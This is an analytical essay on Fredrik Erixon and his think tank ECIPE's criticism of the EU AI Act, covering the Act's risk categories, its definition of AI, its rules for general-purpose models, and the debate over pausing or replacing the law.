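# Fredrik Erixon's case against the EU AI Act

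## Erixon, ECIPE and the law he criticises

Fredrik Erixon is a Swedish economist who directs the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a free-market think tank in Brussels. Since 2023 he has argued in print against the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. He holds that EU lawmakers never settled what they were regulating, combined incompatible kinds of regulation, and hurriedly added rules for the models behind ChatGPT and similar products. He also argues that AI companies are now leaving Europe because of the Act.

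Erixon makes his whole case in a few short essays and columns. His colleagues at ECIPE have written longer papers on the AI Act and on EU digital rules in general, and it is easy to mistake their arguments for his.

### Erixon and his think tank

Erixon began his career as an economist in the Swedish Prime Minister's Office and later worked for the World Bank and as an emerging-market analyst for JP Morgan. According to Convoco's biography, *Dr Frederik Erixon*, he then advised the British government and was chief economist of Timbro, a Swedish free-market think tank, before he co-founded ECIPE in 2006. IMH's biography, *Director, European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), Belgium*, lists philosophy and technological change among his research interests, along with trade and regulatory policy. His interest in philosophy may help explain why his first essay on the AI Act opens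 with Plato.

ECIPE is small, with 16 staff in 2025 against a Belgian average of 36, according to its On Think Tanks directory entry, *European Centre on the International Political Economy*. The entry also names Razeen Sally as Erixon's co-founder. In it, ECIPE traces its outlook to "the classical tradition of free trade and an open world economic order" and says it wants to foster a "culture of evaluation" in Europe, by which it means close public scrutiny of what policies cost and achieve. For the AI Act, this aim matters more than the free-trade outlook, because in all three of the texts on the Act that Erixon signed alone, he complains that the Commission's preparatory analysis hardly looked at the law's effects.

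ECIPE's money comes mostly from Sweden. In 2011 Erixon told a journalist that the centre had a budget of about €1 million and got its base funding from the Free Enterprise Foundation, a Swedish body. The article, Cronin's *Are European Think Tanks Corporate Lobbyists By Another Name?* (2011), also named Pfizer, Nokia, Unilever, Siemens, Nestlé, Nike, Google and BP as contributors. ECIPE had not joined the EU's register of lobbyists at the time, and Erixon called the idea of a think tank registering as an interest representative "insulting". It joined in October 2019, as LobbyFacts' *European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE)* shows, and its declared subjects include data flows, privacy and AI.

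Newer figures come from Blum (2026), in *Think tanks in Brussels*, a paper for the French government's planning body. He writes that ECIPE "operates mainly on public and private funds from Sweden". He counted two funders for ECIPE and 60 for Bruegel, which had the most varied funding in his sample. Blum thinks that relying on a single source makes it more likely that a donor will use the money to exert influence, though he grants that funding does not strictly determine what researchers write. He also found that American technology companies, led by Google, dominate private funding of Brussels think tanks as a group. That finding does not show that they fund ECIPE now. The donor list that includes Google is fifteen years old, and the two funders Blum counted appear to be Swedish, although he relied on what the institutes themselves declare.

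Erixon's view of regulation is older than the AI Act. In 2016 he and Björn Weigel, whom ECIPE also lists among its people, published *The Innovation Illusion: How So Little Is Created by So Many Working So Hard*. They argue that Western economies innovate too little, contrary to the common picture of rapid technological change. They blame the growing share of companies owned by institutional investors, a cautious managerial culture in large firms, the form globalisation has taken, and regulation, which has its own chapter, *The Return of the Regulators* (Erixon and Weigel, 2016).

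Other free-market writers have since cited the book in the debate on digital law. *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), a paper from EPICENTER, a network of like-minded think tanks, cites it while arguing that Europe lags in technology mainly because of hurdles it has created itself: too much regulation, fragmented markets and an aversion to risk. The book, published in 2016, shows that Erixon already expected regulation to hold innovation back before the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, but it is not evidence about the Act itself.

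### What the Act requires

Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act*, an explainer from 2024, describes the law as essentially a product safety regulation, and this is the easiest way into it. EU law already obliges the makers of lifts or medical devices to show that their products are safe before they sell them. The AI Act extends that approach to software, and scales the duties to the risk that a given use poses to people. There are four levels:

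- Unacceptable risk. The Act bans a short list of practices outright. One is social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour and then treats them badly in some unrelated setting.
- High risk. A company may sell the system but has to meet the Act's heaviest duties. Software that ranks job applicants belongs here.
- Limited risk. The duties concern openness only. The developer of a customer-service chatbot, for instance, has to make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine.
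- Minimal risk. Most AI applications, such as spam filters, fall in this group, and the Act leaves them largely alone.

Most of the text concerns high-risk systems. *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, describes two ways a system can fall into this category. It may be part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a car. Or it may be used in one of eight sensitive areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit scoring), law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. A system in one of these areas can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but the company has to document why and register the system in an EU database.

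Under the AI Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants is a "provider" and has most of the duties. It must run a risk management process and examine its training data for possible bias. It must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and give employers instructions that explain how the system works. The design must let a person monitor the system, step in and switch it off. The system must meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the company needs a quality management system that covers all these duties. Before the first sale, the product must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the EU's requirements. Providers of hiring software carry out this assessment themselves. After the sale, the provider must keep monitoring the system's performance. An employer that uses the software is a "deployer" and has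 lighter duties, chiefly to follow the instructions and put competent people in charge of oversight.

Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7%. The caps are lower for small companies.

General-purpose AI models (GPAI models), which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products, do not fit easily into this scheme. The best-known examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT. Safety law usually regulates a product according to its purpose and the risks of that use, but Bruegel points out that these are hard to define for a model with an almost unlimited range of uses. Lawmakers therefore wrote separate duties for the providers of such models. Providers must supply technical documentation and instructions to companies that build on their models,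 though openly licensed models are largely exempt from this requirement. They must also summarise their training data and comply with EU copyright law.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable ones. The Act presumes systemic risk if a model's training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. Bruegel cites estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold, and Meta's Llama 2 about 8 × 10^23, less than a tenth of it. Providers of models with systemic risk have to evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses, report incidents and protect them against intruders. A company that builds its own general-purpose model into hiring software has to comply with both sets of rules, as DLA Piper notes.

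### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024), the chatbot's popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023. By July of that year, Parliament, Council and Commission had begun the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which they settle the final text of an EU law (Ceraulo and Reis, *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin*, 2023). They reached a political deal in December 2023.

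Some feared that the German, French and Italian governments would stop the compromise text until the member states' ambassadors approved it on 2 February 2024 (Verfassungsblog, 2024). Parliament voted for the Act on 13 March and the Council adopted it on 21 May. The EU published it on 12 July, and it entered into force on 1 August as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

Entry into force did not mean that companies had to comply at once. The Act brought in its duties by stages:

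| Original start date | Duties |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on unacceptable practices; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose models; penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | High-risk systems in the eight listed areas; most transparency rules |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk systems in products under existing safety law |

In July 2026 the EU adopted the AI omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the last two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 for high-risk systems. Most of the rules that Erixon criticises as a burden on companies have therefore never applied, which matters for any claim about the damage they have done.

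### What Erixon has signed, and what he has not

Three texts on the Act carry his name alone:

- Erixon's *Plato, Love, and the Philosophical Problem of Europe’s AI Act*, an essay for ECIPE, dates from 2023 by its contents. He refers to "the negotiations taking place now", treats it as undecided whether the law will cover foundation models (the term then current for general-purpose models), and looks ahead to the Data Act, which came into force in January 2024. His subject is the lack of a settled definition of AI.
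- Erixon's *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, an ECIPE post, followed in the autumn of 2025. He was responding to an interview that Gabriele Mazzini, the former Commission official who led the drafting of the Act, had given to the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* dates the interview to 12 September. Erixon would rather see the EU replace the law than delay it.
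- Erixon's *Europe's AI overregulation* (2026), a column from April of that year in the online magazine Encompass, contains his count of AI companies that have left Europe. Only about half of it concerns the AI Act. The rest is about the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms.

He has co-written a few related pieces. He and Matthias Bauer wrote the chapter "Embracing the Potential of Artificial Intelligence" in ECIPE's collection *Improving Europe’s Competitiveness* (April 2024). The collection lists both men as directors, while On Think Tanks names Bauer as ECIPE's leader from 2023 on. In November 2024 Erixon and Oscar Guinea, a senior economist at ECIPE, published "From Compliance to Constraint", an article on digital regulation and productivity, in the journal *EconPol Forum*. The article is listed in IDEAS/RePEc's *Fredrik Erixon*, a catalogue of his publications.

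Erixon and Guinea returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Europe’s competitiveness problem is a technology problem*, which names the AI Act and the EU's data protection and platform laws as the three laws that have done most damage to Europe's digital economy. They write that the Act "dulled many innovative projects in Europe before it was implemented", but give no example. Erixon is as responsible for these joint texts as Bauer and Guinea are, but outsiders cannot tell which arguments began with him.

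Between the proposal in April 2021 and the Act's adoption in May 2024, Erixon signed one essay of his own on the law and, at most, co-wrote one chapter. On Encompass' *Contributors* page, his April 2021 article is about platform content, and no later one deals with the AI Act until the two from 2026. This list of his writing may have gaps, since he writes regularly for newspapers and magazines.

His own account of those years is different. In the 2025 post he says he had heard people make Mazzini's points ever since discussion of an AI law heated up four or five years earlier, and had heard himself "voicing the same concerns". He also remembers Mazzini from the early discussions. There is no reason to doubt that he said such things at meetings in Brussels, but his written criticism starts in 2023, when the negotiations were far advanced, and his written criticism of the rules for general-purpose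 models followed two years later.

Much of ECIPE's work on the subject is by people other than Erixon. ECIPE has published texts on the Act by Williamson and by Lee-Makiyama and Lozano, whose arguments overlap with Erixon's in places. In *Breaking Barriers, Boosting Growth*, Guinea, Sharma and colleagues (2025) argue for simplifying the EU's digital rules as a whole. Guinea and Vanika Sharma also wrote ECIPE's *The Future of European Digital Competitiveness*, the source of the figure that the EU now has "nearly 100 tech-focused laws". Erixon signed none of these. Guinea's work is the easiest to mistake for Erixon's, because the two have also written about digital regulation together.

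## The objection that the Act does not know what it regulates

Erixon opens his 2023 essay with Plato's *Symposium*, in which the guests at an Athenian dinner party take turns praising love. One speaker takes love to be a god, another a force in the body, and a third an inborn need. Socrates then asks what love is in essence. Erixon thinks EU lawmakers never settled the equivalent questions about AI: what intelligence is, what makes it artificial, and whether the worry is about machines or people.

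Erixon argues that lawmakers who have not settled what they are regulating fall back on "vague proxies of the real thing". They add and remove items one at a time as particular worries come up, and because the worries differ in kind, the rules do too. The resulting law, he says, combines three types of regulation that can apply different standards to the same action.

### A definition that kept changing

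Erixon counts four definitions of AI up to April 2021. The first was in a 2019 paper by the High-Level Expert Group, outside advisers whom the Commission had appointed. The other three were in the Commission's ethical guidelines of the same year, its 2020 White Paper and the proposal for the Act. The Council and Parliament then tried more versions, some taken from the OECD.

Erixon gets one detail wrong when he contrasts the advisers with the Commission in 2019. According to Smuha and Yeung's *The European Union's AI Act*, the expert group wrote the ethics guidelines and the Commission only endorsed them. Smuha coordinated the group and Yeung sat on it. The guidelines were also voluntary. Later changes to the definition are better evidence for his objection. The Council narrowed it in December 2022, and Parliament widened it again in June 2023.

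Both sides in that quarrel, however, understood well enough which software they were arguing about. They disagreed about how much of it the law should cover, which had little to do with the nature of intelligence. Ojanen (2025) writes in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* that the Council and the AI industry wanted a definition tied to machine learning, so that companies could be sure where they stood. Supporters of a broad definition feared that a narrow one would leave out systems that threaten people's rights.

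The definition of AI in the final text closely follows the OECD's. It covers machine-based systems that work with some degree of autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition does not depend on a theory of intelligence, and defenders of the Act can fairly reply to Erixon that it should not. A law on medicines can define a medicine without settling what health is, so long as companies and courts can tell which products the law covers.

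It is less certain that they can do so here. The definition sets no minimum level of autonomy, and a system can count as AI even if it never adapts after release. The definition does exclude some simpler software, and in 2025 the Commission published separate guidelines on what it covers. Erixon's objection is much stronger as a criticism of the Act's drafting than as a claim about the nature of AI.

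People who do not share his politics also support his claim that lawmakers patched the text item by item. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, Kaminski and Selbst (2026) call the Act a "complicated Frankenstein" and trace almost all of its bans to news stories about particular uses of AI. They also compare its three years of drafting with the history of EU data protection law, in which decades of national law and an EU directive preceded the present regulation.

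Erixon takes the constant adding and withdrawing as a sign that lawmakers did not understand the effects of their own rules, but it can also be a sign that they were learning. Ojanen argues that the Act would have been badly out of date without the late provisions on general-purpose models.

### Three kinds of regulation in one law

Erixon finds three "regulatory cultures" in the Act: product safety, fundamental rights and the precautionary principle, which allows regulators to act against a possible serious harm before anyone has proved it. He expects these cultures to conflict because the same action can fall under more than one.

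Erixon is right on this point, and software for scoring loan applicants shows how this could happen. Under the Act's product safety rules, the provider identifies and reduces the risks, then may accept any remaining risk that is tolerable. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls this "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". Kaminski and Selbst explain that the question under EU rights law is normally whether someone has violated a right, not whether the harm exceeded some measurable level. If the software wrongly marks down a small share of female applicants, the provider might treat that as an acceptable residual risk, but a lender who relies on the software discriminates unlawfully against each of those women.

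Almada and Petit (2025) draw a different lesson from the combination of product safety and fundamental rights. In *The EU AI Act*, they warn that it can fail if lawmakers ignore the structural differences between the two traditions. In the abstract of another version, they call the Act a "legal medley" that may deliver too little of both. Erixon worries about companies that face too many overlapping duties, while Almada and Petit worry at least as much about the people the duties should protect.

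Kaminski and Selbst show where the Act's protection could fall short. Outside assessors check AI systems that could affect physical safety, but providers mostly certify their own systems when the risk is to fundamental rights. The authorities that enforce the Act are often product regulators; Finland chose its transport and communications agency as the main contact point. People harmed by a system cannot sue its provider under the Act. These are reasons to strengthen the rights in the law, which is not what Erixon wants.

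The same two scholars offer a partial defence of the design. People in the EU already have rights under data protection law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, so a law on AI can focus on how companies build and check their systems. On that reading, the two standards in the credit example have different purposes: discrimination law protects people's rights, while the AI Act governs how the company builds and checks its system. The company still has to meet both, but it would have to obey discrimination law even without the AI Act.

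Precaution is the weakest item on Erixon's list. He cites no provision as an example of it. Kaminski and Selbst doubt that the Act is precautionary, since its first article gives the uptake of AI the same weight as protection from harm, and its bans are narrow. In Erixon's defense, the duties for high-risk systems apply before a particular system has hurt anyone, but this is true of most product safety law.

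The drafting history also gives Erixon little support. He complains that the Commission departed from the approach of its expert group, but he would probably have liked the Act even less if the Commission had followed the group's advice. In June 2019 the group recommended a precautionary approach to applications with unacceptable risks, which the Commission ignored altogether in its White Paper, according to Smuha and Yeung. The group also wanted its ethics guidelines to be mandatory in the public sector.

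### Why the EU chose this form

Erixon himself mentions a more ordinary reason for the Act's structure, which is that the EU has clear legal competence in product safety. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and its power over the internal market is broad. Lawmakers who wanted to protect rights from AI therefore had good reason to do it through rules on products.

Two of Erixon's ECIPE colleagues, Lee-Makiyama and Lozano Rodriguez (2024), take this kind of explanation further in their brief *Empires of Exceptionalism*. They compare the Act with SB 1047, a Californian bill on the largest AI models that the state's governor vetoed in September 2024. In a footnote, they thank Erixon for his input to the initial drafting.

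They argue that the EU needed binding law because of its peculiar structure. Fundamental rights vary in scope and protection between member states, and national AI laws might have split the single market if the EU had waited. The Act also restrains governments, for example by banning social scoring, and they connect this restraint with Europe's recent history of mass surveillance and genocide. They conclude that other countries have little to learn from the Act.

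Lee-Makiyama and Lozano Rodriguez are not defending the Act. They also say that EU planners wanted to slow AI down so that Europe could catch up, a motive they call well known but do not document. But their explanation of the Act's messy structure differs from Erixon's in the Plato essay, which blames the missing definition of AI. If his colleagues are right, even a perfect definition would not have produced a tidy law, because the EU would still have had to protect rights through market rules.

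### The evidence behind the risk categories

Erixon calls the Commission's impact assessment, its study of the proposal's expected costs, benefits and alternatives, "light on analysis", but he gives no example. *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!* (Grozdanovski and De Cooman, 2023) examines the evidence, so it is a better source for testing the charge.

The Commission listed its sources as an external study, public consultations, five closed expert webinars, more than fifty conferences and roundtables, a literature review and a catalogue of 132 uses of AI. Grozdanovski and De Cooman could not obtain the study and had not attended the webinars, so they concentrated on the 2020 consultation about the White Paper, which drew 1,216 respondents from 49 countries.

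Grozdanovski and De Cooman found that the Commission had asked people whether they accepted its definition of "high risk" rather than how they would define it. About 22% agreed with the definition, fewer than 5% disagreed, and 63% did not answer. In their free-text comments, respondents favoured rules for particular sectors, but the Commission proposed a single law for all of them. Grozdanovski and De Cooman suspect that it had already chosen its approach and used the consultation to confirm it, though they accept that it had no formal duty to follow the answers.

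That is a fair criticism of the procedure, but it is not enough to prove Erixon's point. A consultation records the opinions of people who chose to respond, nearly 60% of them from five countries, and opinions are poor evidence of how much harm AI does. Some of the figures also count against him. Around 38% of respondents wanted new legislation, another 29% thought existing law might have gaps, and fewer than 3% considered it adequate.

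In June 2024, the law professor Martin Ebers attacked the risk categories more directly. He finds that the Act is not truly risk-based, because empirical evidence does not adequately support the list of high-risk uses and because lawmakers did not weigh the benefits of AI against its risks. He blames rushed political compromises for many provisions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, commissioned the study and publicised it in *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024). Its members have an obvious interest in such a finding, but Ebers's criticism of the evidence is close to what Grozdanovski and De Cooman had concluded the year before.

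These critics object to how lawmakers sorted uses into risk levels. Few object to grading rules by risk as such. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) wrote in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, when the proposal was new, that different rules for different levels of risk made sense, although they expected other provisions to achieve little.

Ebers thinks the EU can fix this without a new law. The Commission can revise the list of high-risk uses, and it can issue guidelines and approve technical standards that take account of benefits as well as risks. Ojanen notes that the Commission may add new high-risk uses only within the areas already on the list. The Commission also cannot change the definition of AI, only interpret it, so Ebers's proposals would improve the classification without resolving Erixon's original complaint.

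### Deleting the word "AI"

Erixon offers a remedy only in his last paragraph, and it changes the direction of the essay. He writes that nobody would need to define AI if the rules ignored whether it was an input to a product or service. Much existing law already works like this. Singling out AI would mean giving up "safer, less biased and lower cost ways of doing things".

ECIPE had published the same argument in 2021, in a guest post by the consultant Brian Williamson. Williamson's *In Defence of Machines* called for the law to set one standard for a service, "whether AI is an input to production or not". Erixon's wording is very close, but he does not name Williamson.

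Williamson compares AI with steam power. Governments regulated railways, which used steam, but did not regulate steam itself. He answers the objection that AI acts on its own by pointing out that a steam engine's speed governor did too. Steam engines were dangerous, and he thinks letting the operator override the governor would have been unwise. He likewise criticises the proposal's demand for a "stop" button on high-risk systems, because it could make some of them more dangerous.

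He then suggests testing each high-risk category by deleting "AI" and asking whether you would apply the same rules to what is left. His example is credit scoring. If assessing whether someone can repay a loan is a high-risk activity, he argues, it should be high-risk no matter who or what does it. He quotes the US Federal Trade Commission, which had said that it took credit discrimination seriously whether an algorithm or a person caused it.

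Suppose, then, that one bank buys an AI scorer, another uses software that adds up points from a table its staff wrote by hand, and a third leaves the decision to a loan officer. The points table falls outside the Act, because people defined all of its rules. EU law treats the three as follows, once the postponed high-risk rules apply in December 2027:

| Duty | AI scorer | Automated points table | Loan officer |
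|---|---|---|---|
| No discrimination by sex or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess whether the borrower can repay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human review on request, if the decision is fully automated | Yes | Yes | Does not arise |
| Bias checks on training data, technical file, logs, conformity assessment | Yes | No | No |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment by the bank before first use | Yes | No | No |

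The test does show unequal treatment. All three banks face the same ban on discrimination, but only the first must use a supplier that has prepared and documented its method in advance. Williamson goes too far when he calls this a culture of innovation "only with permission", at least for credit scoring, where the provider assesses its own product and doesn't need an authority's approval.

Many lenders use a method between the first two, a simple statistical formula whose weights a computer has fitted to past loans. It is not obvious from the Act's definition whether such a formula "infers" in the relevant sense. Erixon's worry about the definition matters in practice for these lenders, because the answer determines whether the last two rows of the table apply to them.

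Defenders of the Act have a good reason for treating AI differently. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the protection of fundamental rights as unprecedented in this family of product laws. The justification is that AI can be opaque, complex, dependent on data and partly autonomous. The Commission feared that opacity would make existing law harder to apply and enforce.

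In credit, for example, a ban on discrimination helps only if someone can prove that discrimination took place. A rejected applicant sees one decision, but the bias may be visible only across thousands of them, in a model that nobody at the bank can explain. A flawed scoring model also does harm on a larger scale than a prejudiced loan officer, because it repeats its errors at every bank that buys it.

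Williamson replies that human decisions are also opaque, as well as inconsistent and sometimes corrupt. He says a machine is easier to examine because one can see how it responds to a whole range of cases. This is a strong point, but it holds only for people with access to the machine. An outside regulator needs the documentation and logs that the Act requires, so Williamson's best argument for trusting machines depends partly on the kind of duties he opposes.

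Williamson and Erixon both appeal to technology neutrality, the principle that a rule should address an activity or its effects, whatever technology is used. The EU wrote it into its telecoms rules in 2002 to stop regulators favouring one type of network over another. Ojanen finds that the Act is largely neutral between different AI techniques, because it mostly regulates uses. Williamson and Erixon want it to be neutral between AI and everything else as well.

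Ojanen thinks neutral rules tend to stay usable for longer, but are also vague, so standards bodies, agencies and courts have to decide what they mean. He doubts that neutrality, a principle from telecoms, suits AI, which has no single purpose and can carry the prejudices in old data into new decisions. But he judges a law by how long it stays usable, and does not test whether special rules for AI push companies towards worse methods. Erixon and Williamson assert that they do, but cite no case in which this effect was measured.

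EU credit law already contains something close to their remedy. Under the revised Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, borrowers can ask for an explanation and a human review whenever a lender's assessment involves automated processing of their data. This right covers both the points table and the AI scorer, and it doesn't depend on a definition of AI. Lawmakers could not extend all of the AI Act's duties in the same way, because a duty to check training data for bias makes sense only for a system that has learned from data.

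## General-purpose models, overlapping laws, and whether to pause or replace the Act

When Erixon wrote his Plato essay in 2023, lawmakers were still deciding whether the Act would cover general-purpose models. By autumn 2025 the rules for those models applied, and Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's lead drafter, had criticised them in a Swiss newspaper. Erixon responded with a post whose title suggests cancelling the Act and presenting a better one.

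Erixon reports Mazzini's complaint that lawmakers had more or less finished the Act when ChatGPT alarmed them, and that they rushed in new sections nobody had time to think through. By Erixon's account, Mazzini wants the EU to halt the Act and write a better law, if it needs one at all. Erixon shares these concerns, but he denies that the rules for general-purpose models are the whole problem. He also sees "big problems" in the Act's basic legal concepts and in its attempt to protect rights through a law about one fast-changing technology, as he argued in his 2023 essay.

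Mazzini's view is closer to Erixon's than Erixon suggests. In the interview excerpts that Silicon Continent quotes, Mazzini doubts "whether AI technology should be regulated at all" and says the EU should have closed specific legal gaps instead. Silicon Continent agrees with Erixon that the rush explains only some of the Act's faults. The high-risk categories and the elaborate system of national authorities were in the text before ChatGPT appeared.

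### How the model rules got into the Act

Erixon's post dates the ChatGPT model that alarmed lawmakers to early 2024. That can't be right, because they had already reached their political deal on the Act in December 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The post attributes the date to Mazzini, but the mistake is probably Erixon's. In Silicon Continent's version of the interview, ChatGPT appeared when the Council was a week from finishing its draft, which fits 2022.

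The correct date gives lawmakers about a year to react. They also did not start from nothing, as the successive texts show:

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No separate rules; duties depend on a system's intended purpose |
| November 2021 | Council draft | Mentions general-purpose systems, but mostly to leave them out |
| December 2022 | Council's agreed position | Some high-risk duties for systems that customers might put to high-risk uses; the Commission would work out the details later, after an impact assessment |
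| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties for all foundation models, including risk reduction, testing, documentation and registration |
| December 2023 | Political deal | Basic duties for nearly all models, stricter ones for models with systemic risk |

In 2022 the Council moved from leaving general-purpose systems out of the Act to drafting duties for them. Technology industry groups were publicly opposing the idea by September, two months before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT cannot have caused the dispute.

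It did change the politics. Mazzini describes "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios". Silicon Continent mentions an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, called for a six-month pause in AI development. The terms of the Commission and Parliament were also due to end in 2024, and in Mazzini's words "everyone was keen to pass a law fast".

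The hardest disagreement came at the end of the negotiations, in November 2023, when the French, German and Italian governments opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. They argued that the danger lies in how people apply AI rather than in the technology, which is close to Erixon's view. France and Germany also had young model developers to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The compromise was to regulate these models in two tiers.

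Lawmakers had been discussing general-purpose AI for two years, but they settled the final rules in a hurry. The systemic-risk tier and its computing threshold took shape only in the last weeks of the trilogue. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment had not examined anything like them, and negotiators dropped the Council's plan to study the effects first. Mazzini and Erixon are right on this point, regardless of when ChatGPT was released.

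### Whether models need rules of their own

A rule written in a hurry can still be good. The Future of Life Institute and Andrea Renda, a researcher at the Brussels think tank CEPS, argued that the Act should cover the models themselves, and there are good reasons to agree.

Suppose a small company builds software for ranking job applicants on top of another company's language model, and the model is biased against women because of its training data. The small company can test the rankings and try to correct them, but only the model's provider can inspect the training data or retrain the model. The same bias may also appear in every other product built on the model. If the Act regulated only the final use, it would put the heaviest duties on the small company, which is less able to meet them than the provider.

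Some dangers also arise outside the regulated uses. A criminal can use a model to help write malicious software even if no employer or bank has deployed it for a purpose on the high-risk list.

Erixon's post does not discuss either point. In 2023 he proposed applying the same rules to a service whether or not it uses AI. That doesn't help much with general-purpose models, because one model may end up in thousands of services, and its provider may not know about most of them. This also gives his side its best argument, which is that a provider cannot assess risks that depend on choices its customers have yet to make. The final text partly reflects this, since it requires risk assessment only for the most capable models.

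The Act's method for identifying those models is the weaker part of the design. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), another Brussels think tank, criticised thresholds based on computing power in 2025. Such thresholds are appealing because a provider can estimate the figure before training starts, while nobody can measure a model's dangers in advance. But computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do. Better training methods produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and a model can also gain ability after training by using more computing power to answer a question, so a fixed threshold can exclude dangerous models and include harmless ones.

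The threshold is the kind of proxy Erixon complained about in 2023, though it is hardly vague. The Commission can change it, so this fault is easier to fix than most he lists.

### Companies that cannot tell whether they comply

Erixon gives more space to legal uncertainty than to the model rules. He writes that many companies covered by the Act do not understand what it means for their products, and that they may not invest in a system they are developing if they cannot tell whether it will be lawful in the EU. He offers no data on investment, but there is good evidence of the confusion he describes.

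The Act states its requirements in general terms. For example, a high-risk system must be accurate and robust to an appropriate degree, and the practical details are left to technical standards. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply. Without one, it has to interpret the requirements itself, and the authorities may disagree with its interpretation.

Those standards are very late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

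General-purpose models have no such standards, and the Commission has not asked for any. It points providers to a voluntary code of practice, which does not give them the same presumption of conformity. Erixon calls the drafting of that code a "tormenting process". The final version came out in July 2025, about three weeks before the providers' duties began.

Erixon also argues that the AI Act's effects compound with those of other laws. He names the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Markets Act, and the Data Act, which governs access to data from connected products. He writes that regulations form an "ecology", and says the Commission's analysis for the AI Act had very little on these combined effects.

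Silicon Continent gives an example of how this can happen. An American entrepreneur has built a tutoring program that keeps adjusting lessons to what each child finds difficult. Because it evaluates pupils and steers their learning, the AI Act treats it as high-risk and requires logging, data governance and human oversight. The GDPR tells the same company to collect no more data than it needs and restricts decisions that software makes alone. The entrepreneur said he would stay out of Europe because such a product would soon be illegal there. He was wrong, since high-risk systems remain legal, although the Act does ban software that reads pupils' emotions. But his mistake lends some support to Erixon's concern about companies that are unsure what the law allows.

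Some of Erixon's examples are weaker than others. The Digital Markets Act binds only the largest platforms, so it can't directly burden a European start-up. He says companies have cited it and the Data Act as reasons to keep new AI services out of the EU, but he doesn't name the companies.

A study for the European Parliament by Graux and colleagues, *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU Digital Legislative Framework* (2025), supports the general point in more detail. For example, a bank that uses AI to score borrowers may have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights under the AI Act and its effect on data protection under the GDPR, for largely the same people. The Act lets the bank build the first assessment on the second, which reduces the duplication but does not remove it. Graux and colleagues propose starting with guidance and coordination between authorities and making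 deeper changes to the law only later, so their findings do not lead to Erixon's conclusion that the EU should cancel the Act.

Erixon's colleague Matthias Bauer had made a related argument with Sisto in a 2023 ECIPE paper on product liability, the law that decides who pays when a defective product causes damage. They warned that the EU's planned reform would increase legal risks for companies. Erixon was not a co-author, and his post does not mention liability.

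The EU's 2024 product liability reform does interact with the AI Act. It covers software and allows a court to presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety requirements. A company that misreads a vague duty in the AI Act could therefore be fined and then find it harder to defend a claim for damages. People who suffer harm would see this as an advantage, because the AI Act itself gives them no right to sue the provider. The combined effect is smaller than ECIPE might have feared in 2023, since the Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability.

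### Why Erixon rejects a short pause

By September 2025 several governments wanted to "stop the clock" on the Act, including Denmark, which then held the Council presidency. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, wanted to suspend the next phase, on high-risk systems, until the EU better understood its drawbacks.

Erixon finds two reasonable arguments for a pause. A pause would give authorities time to produce clearer guidance, and it would help Europe present itself as a good place to develop and use AI while it tries to catch up. But he thinks one or two years would be too short for either, given how far Europe has fallen behind in AI investment. He also objects that "pausing the AI Act does not mean improving it".

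Erixon's "hunch" is that changing or delaying the AI Act alone would have little effect on technology or the economy, and that the EU needs to review the whole body of law that affects AI and data. This limits how much damage he can blame on the Act alone, since by his own account removing its burdens would make little difference.

Erixon does not discuss the uncertainty that replacing the Act would create. The present Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption, and its standards are still unfinished five years after the proposal. If it were replaced, a company deciding today whether to build hiring software would go years without knowing even the outline of the next law. Erixon's own argument about uncertainty therefore counts against replacement. He doesn't say what should apply in the meantime, and his post contains no draft of the better regulation mentioned in its title.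 The closest he comes to one is the last paragraph of his 2023 essay.

### What the AI omnibus changed

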